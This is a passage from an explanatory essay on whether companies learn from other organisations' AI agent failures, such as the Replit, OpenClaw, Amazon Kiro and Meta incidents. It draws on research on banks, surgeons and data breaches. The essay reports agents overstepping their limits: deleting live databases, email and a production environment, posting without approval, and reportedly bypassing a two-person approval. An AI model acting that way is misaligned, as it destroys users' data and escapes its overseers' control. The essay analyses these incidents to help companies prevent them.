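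These cases suggest a way to tell sound dismissal from distancing: ask whether the company has checked that the safeguard missing in the accident exists for its own agents. It isn't enough for the safeguard to appear in a policy, or for staff to assume that a supplier provides it. Crane thought Railway's interface should have required confirmation before a deletion. O'Reilly replies that such interfaces exist for automation, and that customers who want a person to confirm an action must build that step themselves. A company could find out which arrangement it has before an agent does, with checks as plain as these:

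| Accident | Missing safeguard | A check a company could make |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A live database that the agent could not change | Use the agent's account to try changing a dummy record in the live system |
| Yue's inbox | An email account without permission to delete | Use the agent's account to try deleting a test message |
| OpenClaw's open panels | A working lock on outside connections | Try to reach the control panel from another network |
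| PocketOS | No live tokens within the agent's reach, and separate backups | Search everything the agent can read for tokens, then restore a backup kept elsewhere |

A company that has made the relevant check can dismiss the failure without much risk, while one that sympathises with the victim but never looks for stray tokens is as exposed as PocketOS was. The check covers only the agents that the company knows about, and a single employee can invalidate the result by saving a new token in the wrong folder. Because companies rarely publish such checks, an outsider who hears "that couldn't happen here" usually can't tell whether the company has checked.

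## The view that caution only postpones the harm

A company that has made all of these checks may still have a serious accident later, because it has checked only the agents it runs today and next year will probably run more of them with more access. On this view, companies do learn from early failures, but they remain under pressure to deploy agents, and what they learn covers only part of the risk.

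Goldman's article supports this view as well as the hopeful one. Goldman wrote that security experts saw OpenClaw as "a preview" of the autonomous systems that enterprises would eventually feel pressure to deploy. McKerchar predicted that powerful agents would "creep into mission-critical workflows" before anyone had robust ways to secure them.

Even security professionals, who might be expected to resist agents, want them. Goldman cites a survey of 1,200 security professionals by Ivanti, which sells IT and security software. Adopting agents was a priority for 87 per cent of security teams. Of the respondents, 77 per cent were at least somewhat comfortable with AI acting without human oversight, though Ivanti's chief security officer thought they should be less comfortable.

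Harm could return in three ways. Employees may use agents despite a ban. Competition and management targets may push companies to bring agents back in an approved form. Large numbers of agents may also fail in ways that could not show up on one person's laptop.

### Employees use agents despite a ban

Unsanctioned use means employees using agents that their company has not approved or does not know about. An emailed ban has the same weakness as Lemkin's code freeze, because it is only an instruction and does not block anyone who ignores it.

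A ban on OpenClaw can be hard to enforce. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* says that the program installs without administrator rights and produces no distinctive network traffic for standard monitoring tools to flag. McKerchar was more optimistic. He wrote that most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block it, and Sophos has added detection for it to its own products. Both may be right, since security software on a laptop can recognise a program that network monitoring misses. But a company's security software does not run on an employee's own computer, and Yue installed her agent on her own computer.

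McKerchar also warned that staff often ignore a "no" that comes without an alternative. An employee who wants help with email and has no approved agent may set one up privately, without the restrictions the company would have imposed. For this reason, TechTarget advises companies to allow OpenClaw in isolated environments under clear rules instead of banning it.

The best evidence that companies lose track of agents is the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 82 per cent of their organisations had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41 per cent of respondents said this had happened more than once. Yet 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. If the 82 and 68 per cent figures both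 cover the whole sample, at least half of the respondents were highly confident even though their organisation had discovered an unknown agent.

Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had a commercial interest in a high number. The headline figure also does not distinguish between unknown agents that can read a test file and those that can change the payroll. Many of these agents may have appeared without anyone breaking a rule. Respondents most often found them in internal automation and scripting (51 per cent), but 40 per cent found them in commercial software with automation built in, where a supplier's update could have introduced them. The survey took place in the month when the first OpenClaw bans began, so it offers little evidence of whether employees obeyed the bans, though it does suggest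 that many companies would have struggled to check.

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of employees had turned to unsanctioned agents for work. According to its footnotes, the figure comes from a survey of about 1,700 data security professionals, who are not a cross-section of employees. The survey took place in July and August 2025, months before OpenClaw existed. Microsoft also sells software for managing agents.

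Other surveys suggest that many workers disregard rules about AI in general. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, and *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half used unapproved tools every month. These figures include chatbots. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot may leak it, but the chatbot cannot delete the original. The surveys support the claim that workers get around bans, but they don't show how many workers have connected an agent to company systems.

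### Agents return in an approved form

A company can also end its own ban. In March 2026, Jensen Huang said that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy, which is an argument for doing so. In the keynote transcript (NVIDIA, 2026), he compared OpenClaw to Linux and HTML, which companies had also needed a plan for. A chief executive who accepts that comparison will worry more about falling behind than about someone else's lost email.

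Huang told the audience that agents on a corporate network could access sensitive information, execute code and communicate externally, and said, "Obviously this can't possibly be allowed." He then presented NemoClaw, Nvidia's version with added security controls. Nvidia profits when companies run more agents, because it sells the chips that AI models run on. In the same speech, Huang imagined giving each of his engineers a yearly token budget worth about half their base pay. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.

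Other suppliers moved just as fast. Axios reported that Anthropic had released Dispatch, which lets people start agent tasks on their computers from their phones, that Perplexity had announced a business version of its agent, and that Snowflake had released an agent for office work. Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing firm Authority Hacker, called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and said it did 90 per cent of what OpenClaw did "in a 90% more secure way", though he offered no measurements. A company that had banned OpenClaw in January could now buy something similar from an established supplier, which made the ban harder to defend. Nick Durkin of Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, told Axios that most companies were still working out who could act, what was allowed and how to track decisions.

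Pressure to lift a ban can also come from a company's own managers. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) says that C-suite leaders were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. If so, the people who can lift a ban are more inclined to do it than frontline staff are.

Amazon's experience shows how a usage target can add to the risk of an approved agent. Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* describes MeshClaw, an in-house tool inspired by OpenClaw that Amazon began to deploy widely in spring 2026. Its agents can sort email, use workplace apps and start the release of new code. Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and it ranked staff on internal leaderboards by the number of tokens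 they used. Some employees said colleagues were giving MeshClaw needless tasks to raise their scores. Needless tasks can also go wrong, so the company was taking on some risk for no benefit.

Amazon told staff that it would not use token counts in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the counts anyway. The company said MeshClaw let thousands of employees automate repetitive work and that it was committed to deploying AI safely. The Stack reports that MeshClaw began as an "enterprise-safe version of OpenClaw" and that more than 39,000 people at Amazon have used it. One employee told the Financial Times, "The default security posture terrifies me." The employee was anonymous and the article describes no accident, so it is hard to tell whether the fear was justified.

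According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, a Meta employee also built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard came down after press coverage. Meta engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer, in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, that many developers were running an internal agent similar to OpenClaw with little or no result, and that overuse of AI had caused outages.

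There is a reasonable case for such incentives. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's approach unhealthy, but he also told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work unless someone gives them a reason to. But a token count rewards use even when the agent has more access than it needs. Amazon and Meta have also invested unusually heavily in AI, so their targets are a poor guide to the pressure inside a typical insurer or retailer.

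### Failures that appear only at scale

A company with hundreds of agents may not know that some of them exist or whose accounts they use, while a hobbyist with one agent usually knows both. If several agents share a login, the records show which account deleted a file but not which agent, and blocking the account stops all of them. An agent can also keep its access after its project has ended and everyone has forgotten it. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this leftover access "retirement debt", and only 21 per cent of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

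Errors can also pass from one agent to another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Checking the summary for false statements would not catch the problem, but a form with required fields would, because the booking agent would stop at the blanks.

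Adding agents to check the work helps less than it might seem. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a company runs many copies of one agent, they all share the same flaws.

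Human review also becomes harder. Suppose one agent takes 50 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each. The owner can review everything in 25 minutes. A company with 200 such agents would need about 83 hours of checking a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. It will almost certainly check only a sample or the riskiest actions, and must then decide in advance which actions are risky.

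Much of this is still a forecast. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. However, coding agents do create helper agents, and employees' agents can interact through shared documents and calendars. Forgotten agents and shared logins are a more immediate concern because they can cause problems without such connections. A company's agents may also interact with agents it doesn't control. If a customer uses an OpenClaw agent to contact the company's customer-service agent, a ban on staff using OpenClaw does not prevent that contact.

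### What early lessons could block

The main reply to this view is that a delay can be useful. A company that waited, for example, avoided the period when nobody screened the skills in OpenClaw's registry. McKerchar saw other controls emerging, including marketplaces of vetted skills and interfaces built for AI models. Staff can also use the time to learn how to restrict and monitor agents, as Valere's researchers began to do on an old computer. Whether waiting reduces total harm also depends on how many more people rely on agents by the time the company adopts them.

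Waiting may not solve prompt injection. McKerchar points out that programmers defeated older attacks by making software keep instructions separate from data, but language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, and it is unclear whether they ever will. A company that postpones its agents until someone fixes this may wait indefinitely, and if it decides to deploy them anyway, it will still need to limit what a compromised agent can do.

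The reply is stronger where failures on a laptop and in a company have the same cause. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the agent-security firm Zenity, found that 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. These organisations had probably granted more access than they meant to, or left a way round the limits. PocketOS made the same mistake with its leftover token. Preventing such errors would also help with connected agents, since Reid and colleagues note that more reliable single agents start fewer errors that can spread.

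Early lessons could therefore help most with agents that return with approval. A company cannot stop its rivals from deploying agents, but it can decide what its own agents are allowed to do before they start work. It can withhold permission to delete and have software enforce the approval steps, which would have protected both Lemkin and Yue. The early failures offer less guidance on usage targets, because hobbyists had no managers tracking their token use.

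The same lessons could reduce unsanctioned use without ending it. Employees have less reason to run a secret agent if the approved one is useful, even if restricted, and a technical block on company machines is more effective than an email telling them not to. Neither measure stops an employee from copying work files to a home computer and running an agent there.

Failures that come from running many agents at once are the hardest to prevent by learning from early accidents. Those accidents showed the danger of leftover tokens and excessive access, and a company can check for both before it deploys anything. But Yue's accident involved one agent on a Mac mini, so it could not show how 200 agents would affect one another, or which of their 10,000 daily actions a person most needed to check.

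## What research says about learning from other organisations' failures

An early accident can protect other companies only if they learn from it. For more than two decades, researchers have tested whether organisations learn from others' failures, mostly in fields that keep good records of failure, such as banking, surgery, spaceflight and drug development. The comparison with AI agents is loose, since a bank collapse is far bigger and rarer than a deleted database. But many of these studies measure whether organisations that saw others fail went on to fail less often themselves, which the OpenClaw bans could not show.

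Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) reviewed this research in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*. They define learning from failure as identifying that something went wrong, working out why, and putting in place a solution that prevents a repeat. By that standard, a company that banned OpenClaw without asking what had gone wrong elsewhere had learned very little, even though it was being careful.

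### How close the victim has to be

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether other institutions' troubles helped American commercial banks survive. They studied trouble at banks and at thrifts, savings institutions that mostly make home loans. They distinguished institutions that collapsed from those that nearly did but recovered, and trouble in a bank's own geographic market from trouble elsewhere.

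Trouble at local banks and thrifts helped banks survive more than trouble at distant ones, so a bank could benefit from the mistakes of a somewhat different business. Banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, while the two were equally useful among thrifts. Drawing on quotes from industry insiders, Dahlin and colleagues explain the result for banks by saying that people forget a bank that collapses, while those at a bank that recovers can still describe both the trouble and the remedy.

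When a local bank collapses, the remaining banks also lose a competitor, which could help them even if they learn nothing. The near-failures are better evidence of learning because the troubled bank stayed open and kept competing. Geography probably matters less for software, where the nearest equivalent of a local market may be a shared supplier, tool or type of customer. An insurer shared none of these with most people running OpenClaw at home.

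*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied individuals, using data on 6,516 heart bypass operations that 71 surgeons performed in Massachusetts between October 1999 and September 2009. The surgeons were learning a new technique, operating on the beating heart instead of stopping it. About 3 per cent of patients died in hospital, and the study counts each death as a failure. The researchers estimated how the odds of death changed with the surgeon's own past successes and failures, and with those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

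Their coefficients imply that each earlier death among colleagues' patients went with about 3.5 per cent lower odds that a surgeon's next patient would die, while each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients went with about 19 per cent higher odds. Each of the surgeon's own successes went with only about 0.7 per cent lower odds, but successes far outnumbered deaths. Colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

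KC and colleagues explain this through the way people assign blame. Surgeons may put their own failures down to bad luck or a very sick patient, but blame a colleague's failures on the colleague. In the factory fire that Cook and Woods studied, blaming the victims stopped people learning. Among the surgeons, blaming the person involved may have helped, because a surgeon who thinks a colleague made a mistake has something specific to avoid. The surgeon will also perform the same operation next week, so can't dismiss the death as irrelevant as easily as a manager can dismiss what happened to Lemkin.

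The surgeons also seem to have learned little from other hospitals. When KC and colleagues added the successes and failures of surgeons performing the same operation at other hospitals in the same state, they found no statistically significant effect. They ran this check to rule out trends across the whole profession, and it does not prove that the effect was zero. Even the effect of failures by a surgeon's own colleagues was significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use, and nobody recorded what the surgeons knew about each other's cases. Still, if heart surgeons learn little from deaths at other hospitals, a bank is unlikely to learn much from a hobbyist's lost email alone.

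Similarity can also hinder learning. Mitsuhashi (2012) studied errors at Japanese companies that run nuclear power plants. Managers paid less attention to an outside event, and learned less from it, if it was almost identical to one they had already experienced or heard about. Companies may therefore learn less from the tenth story of an agent deleting a database than from the first, even if they have never checked their own agents. This would help explain how PocketOS could suffer a deletion nine months after Replit's.

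*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that a biotech project was more likely to fail when other companies had failed on related projects, and less likely when they had succeeded. But the study counts a project as a failure when its developer stops it, and stopping is sometimes the right lesson to draw from others' failures.

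In the study's own example, Pfizer discovered in late-stage trials in December 2006 that torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent $800 million, increased the risk of death. AstraZeneca then ended its own project on the same type of drug. Merck slowed down, studied the underlying biology and developed a drug that showed no sign of raising blood pressure. By the study's measure, AstraZeneca's decision would presumably count as a failure, although it may have spared patients and saved money. Among company responses to OpenClaw, Massive's ban resembles AstraZeneca's exit, while Valere's tests on an old computer are closer to what Merck did.

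### Why a company's own failures teach it more

The surgeons seemed to learn from their successes and not from their failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found the opposite pattern in organisations that launch rockets. The study covers more than 4,600 orbital launches across nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If the loss continued at those rates, more than half of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1 per cent of the knowledge from a success.

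KC and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. A hospital can learn from a patient's death even if the surgeon responsible does not, because the surgeon's colleagues learn from seeing it. They also speculate that launch organisations may dismiss the managers involved in a large failure and leave others to apply the lesson. Desai, however, says in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that managers may fire people, or even replace the entire workforce, when they should treat the failure as a chance to learn.

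For AI agents, this supports Goedecke's suspicion that companies learn the real lessons from their own failures. A company whose agent deletes customer records has its own logs to study and customers who want an explanation, while a company that reads about Lemkin has only some screenshots and an argument about whether he was careless. Failed rocket launches are also unusually easy to learn from, because an explosion is hard to overlook or pass off as a success.

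Some industries have also learned from other companies' accidents. According to Dahlin and colleagues, Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines learned from their own accidents and from those of other airlines. They learned more from accidents with complex causes than from those with simple ones, perhaps because a complex accident is harder to dismiss as pilot error. Baum and Dahlin found that railway companies with more accidents than their peers learned more from those peers than from their own record. Companies within each of these industries run similar equipment for similar purposes, while mainstream companies and hobbyists mostly don't.

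People often miss the cause of an accident because they blame the person nearest to it. The review cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who reported on a re-examination of industrial accidents. Investigators had attributed 70 to 80 per cent of them to operator error, but the re-examination put the figure at 30 to 40 per cent. Lemkin and Crane both made mistakes, but "user error" doesn't explain why such ordinary mistakes could wipe live data.

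Accepting blame seems to go with better results. Dahlin and colleagues also describe a study by Salancik and Meindl of how chief executives explained poor performance. When executives blamed causes inside the company, even for a problem that clearly came from outside, their companies did better later. The candour may not have caused the improvement, since better-run companies may have more candid bosses.

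### The failures nobody hears about

Companies can learn only from the failures they know about, which are an unrepresentative sample. Jerker Denrell explains in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that organisations that fail badly tend to disappear, and that books and the business press concentrate on those that succeed. Anyone who studies the survivors may therefore conclude that a risky practice works, even if it makes no difference on average.

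Suppose that 200 startups use AI agents. Half of them restrict what their agents can do, and each earns $100,000 in a year. The other half give their agents full access. Of these, 80 earn $150,000 because their agents get more done, while the other 20 lose $100,000 each after an agent destroys their data, and close. The average result is the same for both groups:

(80 × $150,000 − 20 × $100,000) ÷ 100 = $100,000

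A visitor who arrives the following year finds 100 cautious startups earning $100,000 each and 80 bold ones earning $150,000 each. Full access seems to be worth an extra $50,000. The visitor could interview every surviving company, record the answers accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the 20 bold startups that failed would be missing from the interviews.

More complete records would solve only part of the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the outcome, calling a gamble "visionary" if it pays off and "reckless" if it doesn't. If Lemkin's application had worked, his nine days of building it with an agent might have been told as a success story about vibe coding.

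Public posts by people such as Lemkin and Crane partly correct the sample by adding failures. But both men recovered their data. A founder who lost everything might have no company left to write about, and an established firm has reasons to keep quiet. UW–Madison's *Study* (2000) describes how Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories, and warns businesses that other firms are likely to disguise theirs. If hobbyists publish their accidents and large companies hide them, agent failures will look to managers like an amateur problem even if they are equally common in both groups.

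The same review of industry histories advises businesses to look for practices that people wrongly blamed for an earlier failure, because most competitors will avoid them. OpenClaw's reputation could lead companies to avoid agents in general. A company that rejects all agents as too dangerous may give up a read-only assistant that could not have caused any of the early accidents.

### Lucky escapes

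People may learn little from even a well-known failure if it ends well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, some that the mission had failed, and others that it had narrowly avoided failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one whose mission failed.

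In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option over a safer one more often than people without it. They felt that the danger was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore accept that an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the live database, hear about a company that got its data back, and feel less worried about the same odds.

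NASA had already shown what this can lead to. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Equally loose foam broke off during the launch of Columbia in January 2003, and this time the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, as strategy+business recounts.

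This may still be consistent with the finding that banks learned more from near-failures than from failures. A bank that nearly failed had visibly been in trouble, and its managers had to act to save it. After a lucky escape, there may be nothing to repair and so no remedy for others to copy. Lemkin's case resembled both. Replit changed its product after the deletion, which gave other suppliers a remedy to copy, but customers who heard only that the rollback had worked could conclude that they were safe.

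Dahlin and colleagues use the term "spurious success" for a bad process that happens to end well, and "spurious failure" for a good process that ends badly. They argue that organisations learn slowly where such results are common. They note that the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70 per cent, while by one disputed estimate the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350 per cent. Better measurement and new definitions explain part of that rise, but outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of hospital care, because a patient can survive a serious mistake or die after excellent treatment. AI agents present a similar problem, since even an unsafe agent finishes most of its tasks without harm.

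### How long a lesson lasts

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied how companies forget in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent new warning to its label.

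After a serious error, companies filed significantly fewer patent applications, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. They also tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, which suggested more attention to safety. The effect then weakened as other goals regained priority, which in time led to new errors. The researchers attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors, and complacency after a long time without trouble. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company could be equally good at safety and its competing goals at the same time.

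This looks less hopeful than the launch study, in which organisations kept 89 per cent of their knowledge after a year, but the two studies measured different things. Madsen and Desai estimated how much past failures still reduced the chance of a new one, while Haunschild and colleagues tracked what companies spent their effort on. A company can stop worrying about an accident and still benefit from it if it has built the lesson into its equipment. An account that cannot delete live records keeps protecting them after everyone who remembers Replit has left. An approval step that staff find tedious is easier to lose, because someone has to keep defending it.

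Both studies also concern organisations that had failures of their own. The drug companies' caution faded even though regulators and investors were watching them. A company that became careful only because of another organisation's accident would probably lose that caution sooner, although neither study tested this.

### After another company's data breach

The closest parallel to the agent failures is a data breach, in which an outsider obtains a company's private records. Breaches are common and often public, and other companies in the industry tend to use similar software. In *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, Ashraf (2022) found that after a breach at a peer, American firms that had not been breached themselves had fewer material weaknesses in later periods. Material weaknesses are serious flaws in a company's controls over its financial reporting. This is some of the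 best evidence that companies improve after someone else's security failure. But the measure covers only financial controls, and a company could improve those and still leave its customer database badly protected.

Publicity also affects whom companies want as directors. The thesis *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* examines the large breaches at the retailer Target and the credit-reporting company Equifax. The breaches made IT risk more noticeable without changing other firms' actual risk, and those firms changed their preferences for directors with IT skills. Such directors may ask better questions about permissions, but those questions could take years to affect what software is able to delete.

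Some precautions do not prevent failures. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* reports that attacked firms raised their cash from 23 per cent of assets to almost 27 per cent and kept it high for years. Nearby firms in the same industry also increased their cash. A reserve can help a company survive an attack, but it does not help the customers whose records are stolen. The nearby firms had plainly noticed the breach and judged it relevant, which are the first two of the five steps, but they then protected mainly themselves.

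Breached companies themselves react more strongly, though not always in the most useful way. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) uses job postings to show that after a breach firms seek more cybersecurity staff, but also more public relations and legal staff. Public scrutiny pushed them towards the security hiring. Companies that only hear about another company's agent failure don't face that scrutiny. After the Replit deletion, the angry posts were about Replit and Lemkin, not about what other companies' agents could delete.

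Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, show that the gap between victims and bystanders can be large. They studied 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, in 2019 or 2020. They matched each one to an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry that had reported no attack, and compared the security products both groups used in 2018 and 2022.

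| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core types of security covered, out of four | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security functions covered, out of five | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The four core types are firewalls, protection for individual devices, systems that collect and analyse security records, and tools that manage who may access what. The access tools are closest to the problem of an agent's permissions. Organisations that had not been attacked doubled their number of products but covered no more of the core types than before, even though many must have heard about ransomware, since it was hitting businesses like theirs.

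The comparison measures only how much more the victims changed than the unattacked companies, so it can't show that the unattacked companies learned nothing. Anything both groups learned from attacks in general drops out of the result. The unattacked companies did add some new functions, which could reflect lessons from attacks on others or growth in the market. Companies may also copy each other's purchases without understanding the reasons for them. Hajizada and colleagues cite research on Finnish security managers who used a "let's follow others" strategy when choosing products.

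Acting early seems to help. The same paper cites a finding by Gandal and colleagues that companies which adopted security products before an incident were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. So if a company changes its practice because of another company's accident, the change can prevent harm as well as delay it. However, most strong reactions come from companies that have already been hurt.

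### How Replit and OpenClaw measure up

Across these studies, organisations learn most from a failure when the victim resembles them, the damage is obvious and the cause is clear. Dahlin and colleagues add that accidents do more to reduce later ones when they are more recent, larger or more heavily publicised. The Replit and OpenClaw incidents were heavily publicised but met the other conditions less well.

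Lemkin closely resembled other startup founders, but had little in common with a hospital or an insurer, which would not normally let one person build an application on live data in nine days. Replit's other customers had the best reason to pay attention, since their data depended on the same design. The loss was visible for about a day, until the rollback worked. After that, the deletion was the kind of near miss that Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated as a success.

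Anyone who looked past the agent's talk of panic could see fairly clearly that the incident happened because the database was shared and nothing enforced the freeze. But some of the coverage focused on missing backups or vibe coding instead.

OpenClaw's victims were mostly hobbyists, and counts of open control panels did not show how much they lost. The failures also had different causes. Open panels, malicious add-ons and the incident with Yue's inbox each needed a different remedy, so the easiest single response was to ban the product.

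The incident with Yue's inbox came closest to meeting the similarity condition, since staff at almost any company have a crowded mailbox and would like help with it. A manager could also understand the cause without technical training. But it probably did the least damage of the well-known failures, and a board is unlikely to change a company's permissions over personal email.

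## Whether large companies repeated the early failures

Incidents after July 2025 are a rough test of how widely companies learned from the Replit deletion. That deletion supported two rules. An agent should have no permission to destroy live data unless its task requires it, and software should enforce any approval step. If companies had adopted these rules, losses from broad permissions and missing approval steps should have become rarer, especially at companies with plenty of engineers to apply them. Amazon and Meta both have plenty of engineers, but each had an incident within eight months of the deletion.

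### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, suffered a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025, according to four people familiar with the matter whose account the Financial Times published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the details. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." That is often the quickest way to repair a test copy, but on a production system it cuts customers off until the rebuild finishes.

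According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need that approval. The newspaper's sources also described another outage, which involved the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without stepping in, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable."

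Amazon replied that the December interruption resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

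The two sides disagree about how much the outage mattered and whether there was another one. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also reports Amazon saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something broke inside Amazon that the company does not count as an AWS outage, but outsiders can't check this. The most prominent dispute is over whether to blame the user or the AI, but it matters least for judging whether large companies learned from Replit's failure, because Kiro had too much access in both accounts.

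Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an agent that inherits excessive access may try a deletion on its first task, even if a person had held that access for years without using it. Limiting the access protects against deletions by people, scripts and agents.

Neither account makes clear what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation. Someone may have switched it off, or an engineer may have approved the deletion. If an engineer did approve it, an approval step existed and failed, and AWS lacked a second person to look at the plan. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says instead that the agent "bypassed" the two-person approval. A company that thinks an agent got past a control will try to strengthen it, rather than extend it as it would if it knew the control had not applied.

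AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and also trained staff. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The Decoder suggested that the new safeguards were hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. That criticism seems too strong, because companies often add safeguards against human mistakes. But AWS evidently made peer review mandatory only after its own outage, although Replit's failure had been public for five months.

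*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a meeting Amazon held in March 2026 after a series of outages on its shopping website and app. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to CNBC. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was a team's error, which its systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should have." These outages are weaker evidence about agents, because a person, rather than an agent, can release AI-written code. Even so, Amazon admitted for the second time in about a month that its systems had failed to contain a mistake.

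### Meta, March 2026

The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, wrote that a software engineer at the company used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval.

The colleague followed the advice, which led to some engineers gaining access to systems they were not supposed to see, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The exposure lasted about two hours and included sensitive company and user data. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of it, and Meta said that no user data was mishandled. As far as anyone knows, the incident was a near miss, but Meta still rated it SEV1, which Futurism describes as the second most serious level on the company's scale.

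A Meta spokesperson argued that the agent had only answered a question and had made no technical changes. A notice in the footer marked the answer as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew they were dealing with a bot. The spokesperson attributed the outcome to the engineer who acted on the advice without knowing better or making other checks.

This defence is partly convincing. People post bad advice on forums too, and a company where one wrong answer can expose private data has a problem that predates agents. An enforced approval step would have let the first engineer read the answer before it appeared, but the engineer might have missed the mistake and approved it. A check on the change to access rights would have been more reliable, since it would catch bad advice from any source. Engadget also reports, without giving details, that Meta's internal review found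 other problems that contributed to the breach, so the unapproved post may not have been the decisive failure.

About a month before the incident, Wired reported that a Meta executive had ordered OpenClaw kept off work laptops. That order did not restrict what Meta's own agent could post.

### PocketOS, April 2026

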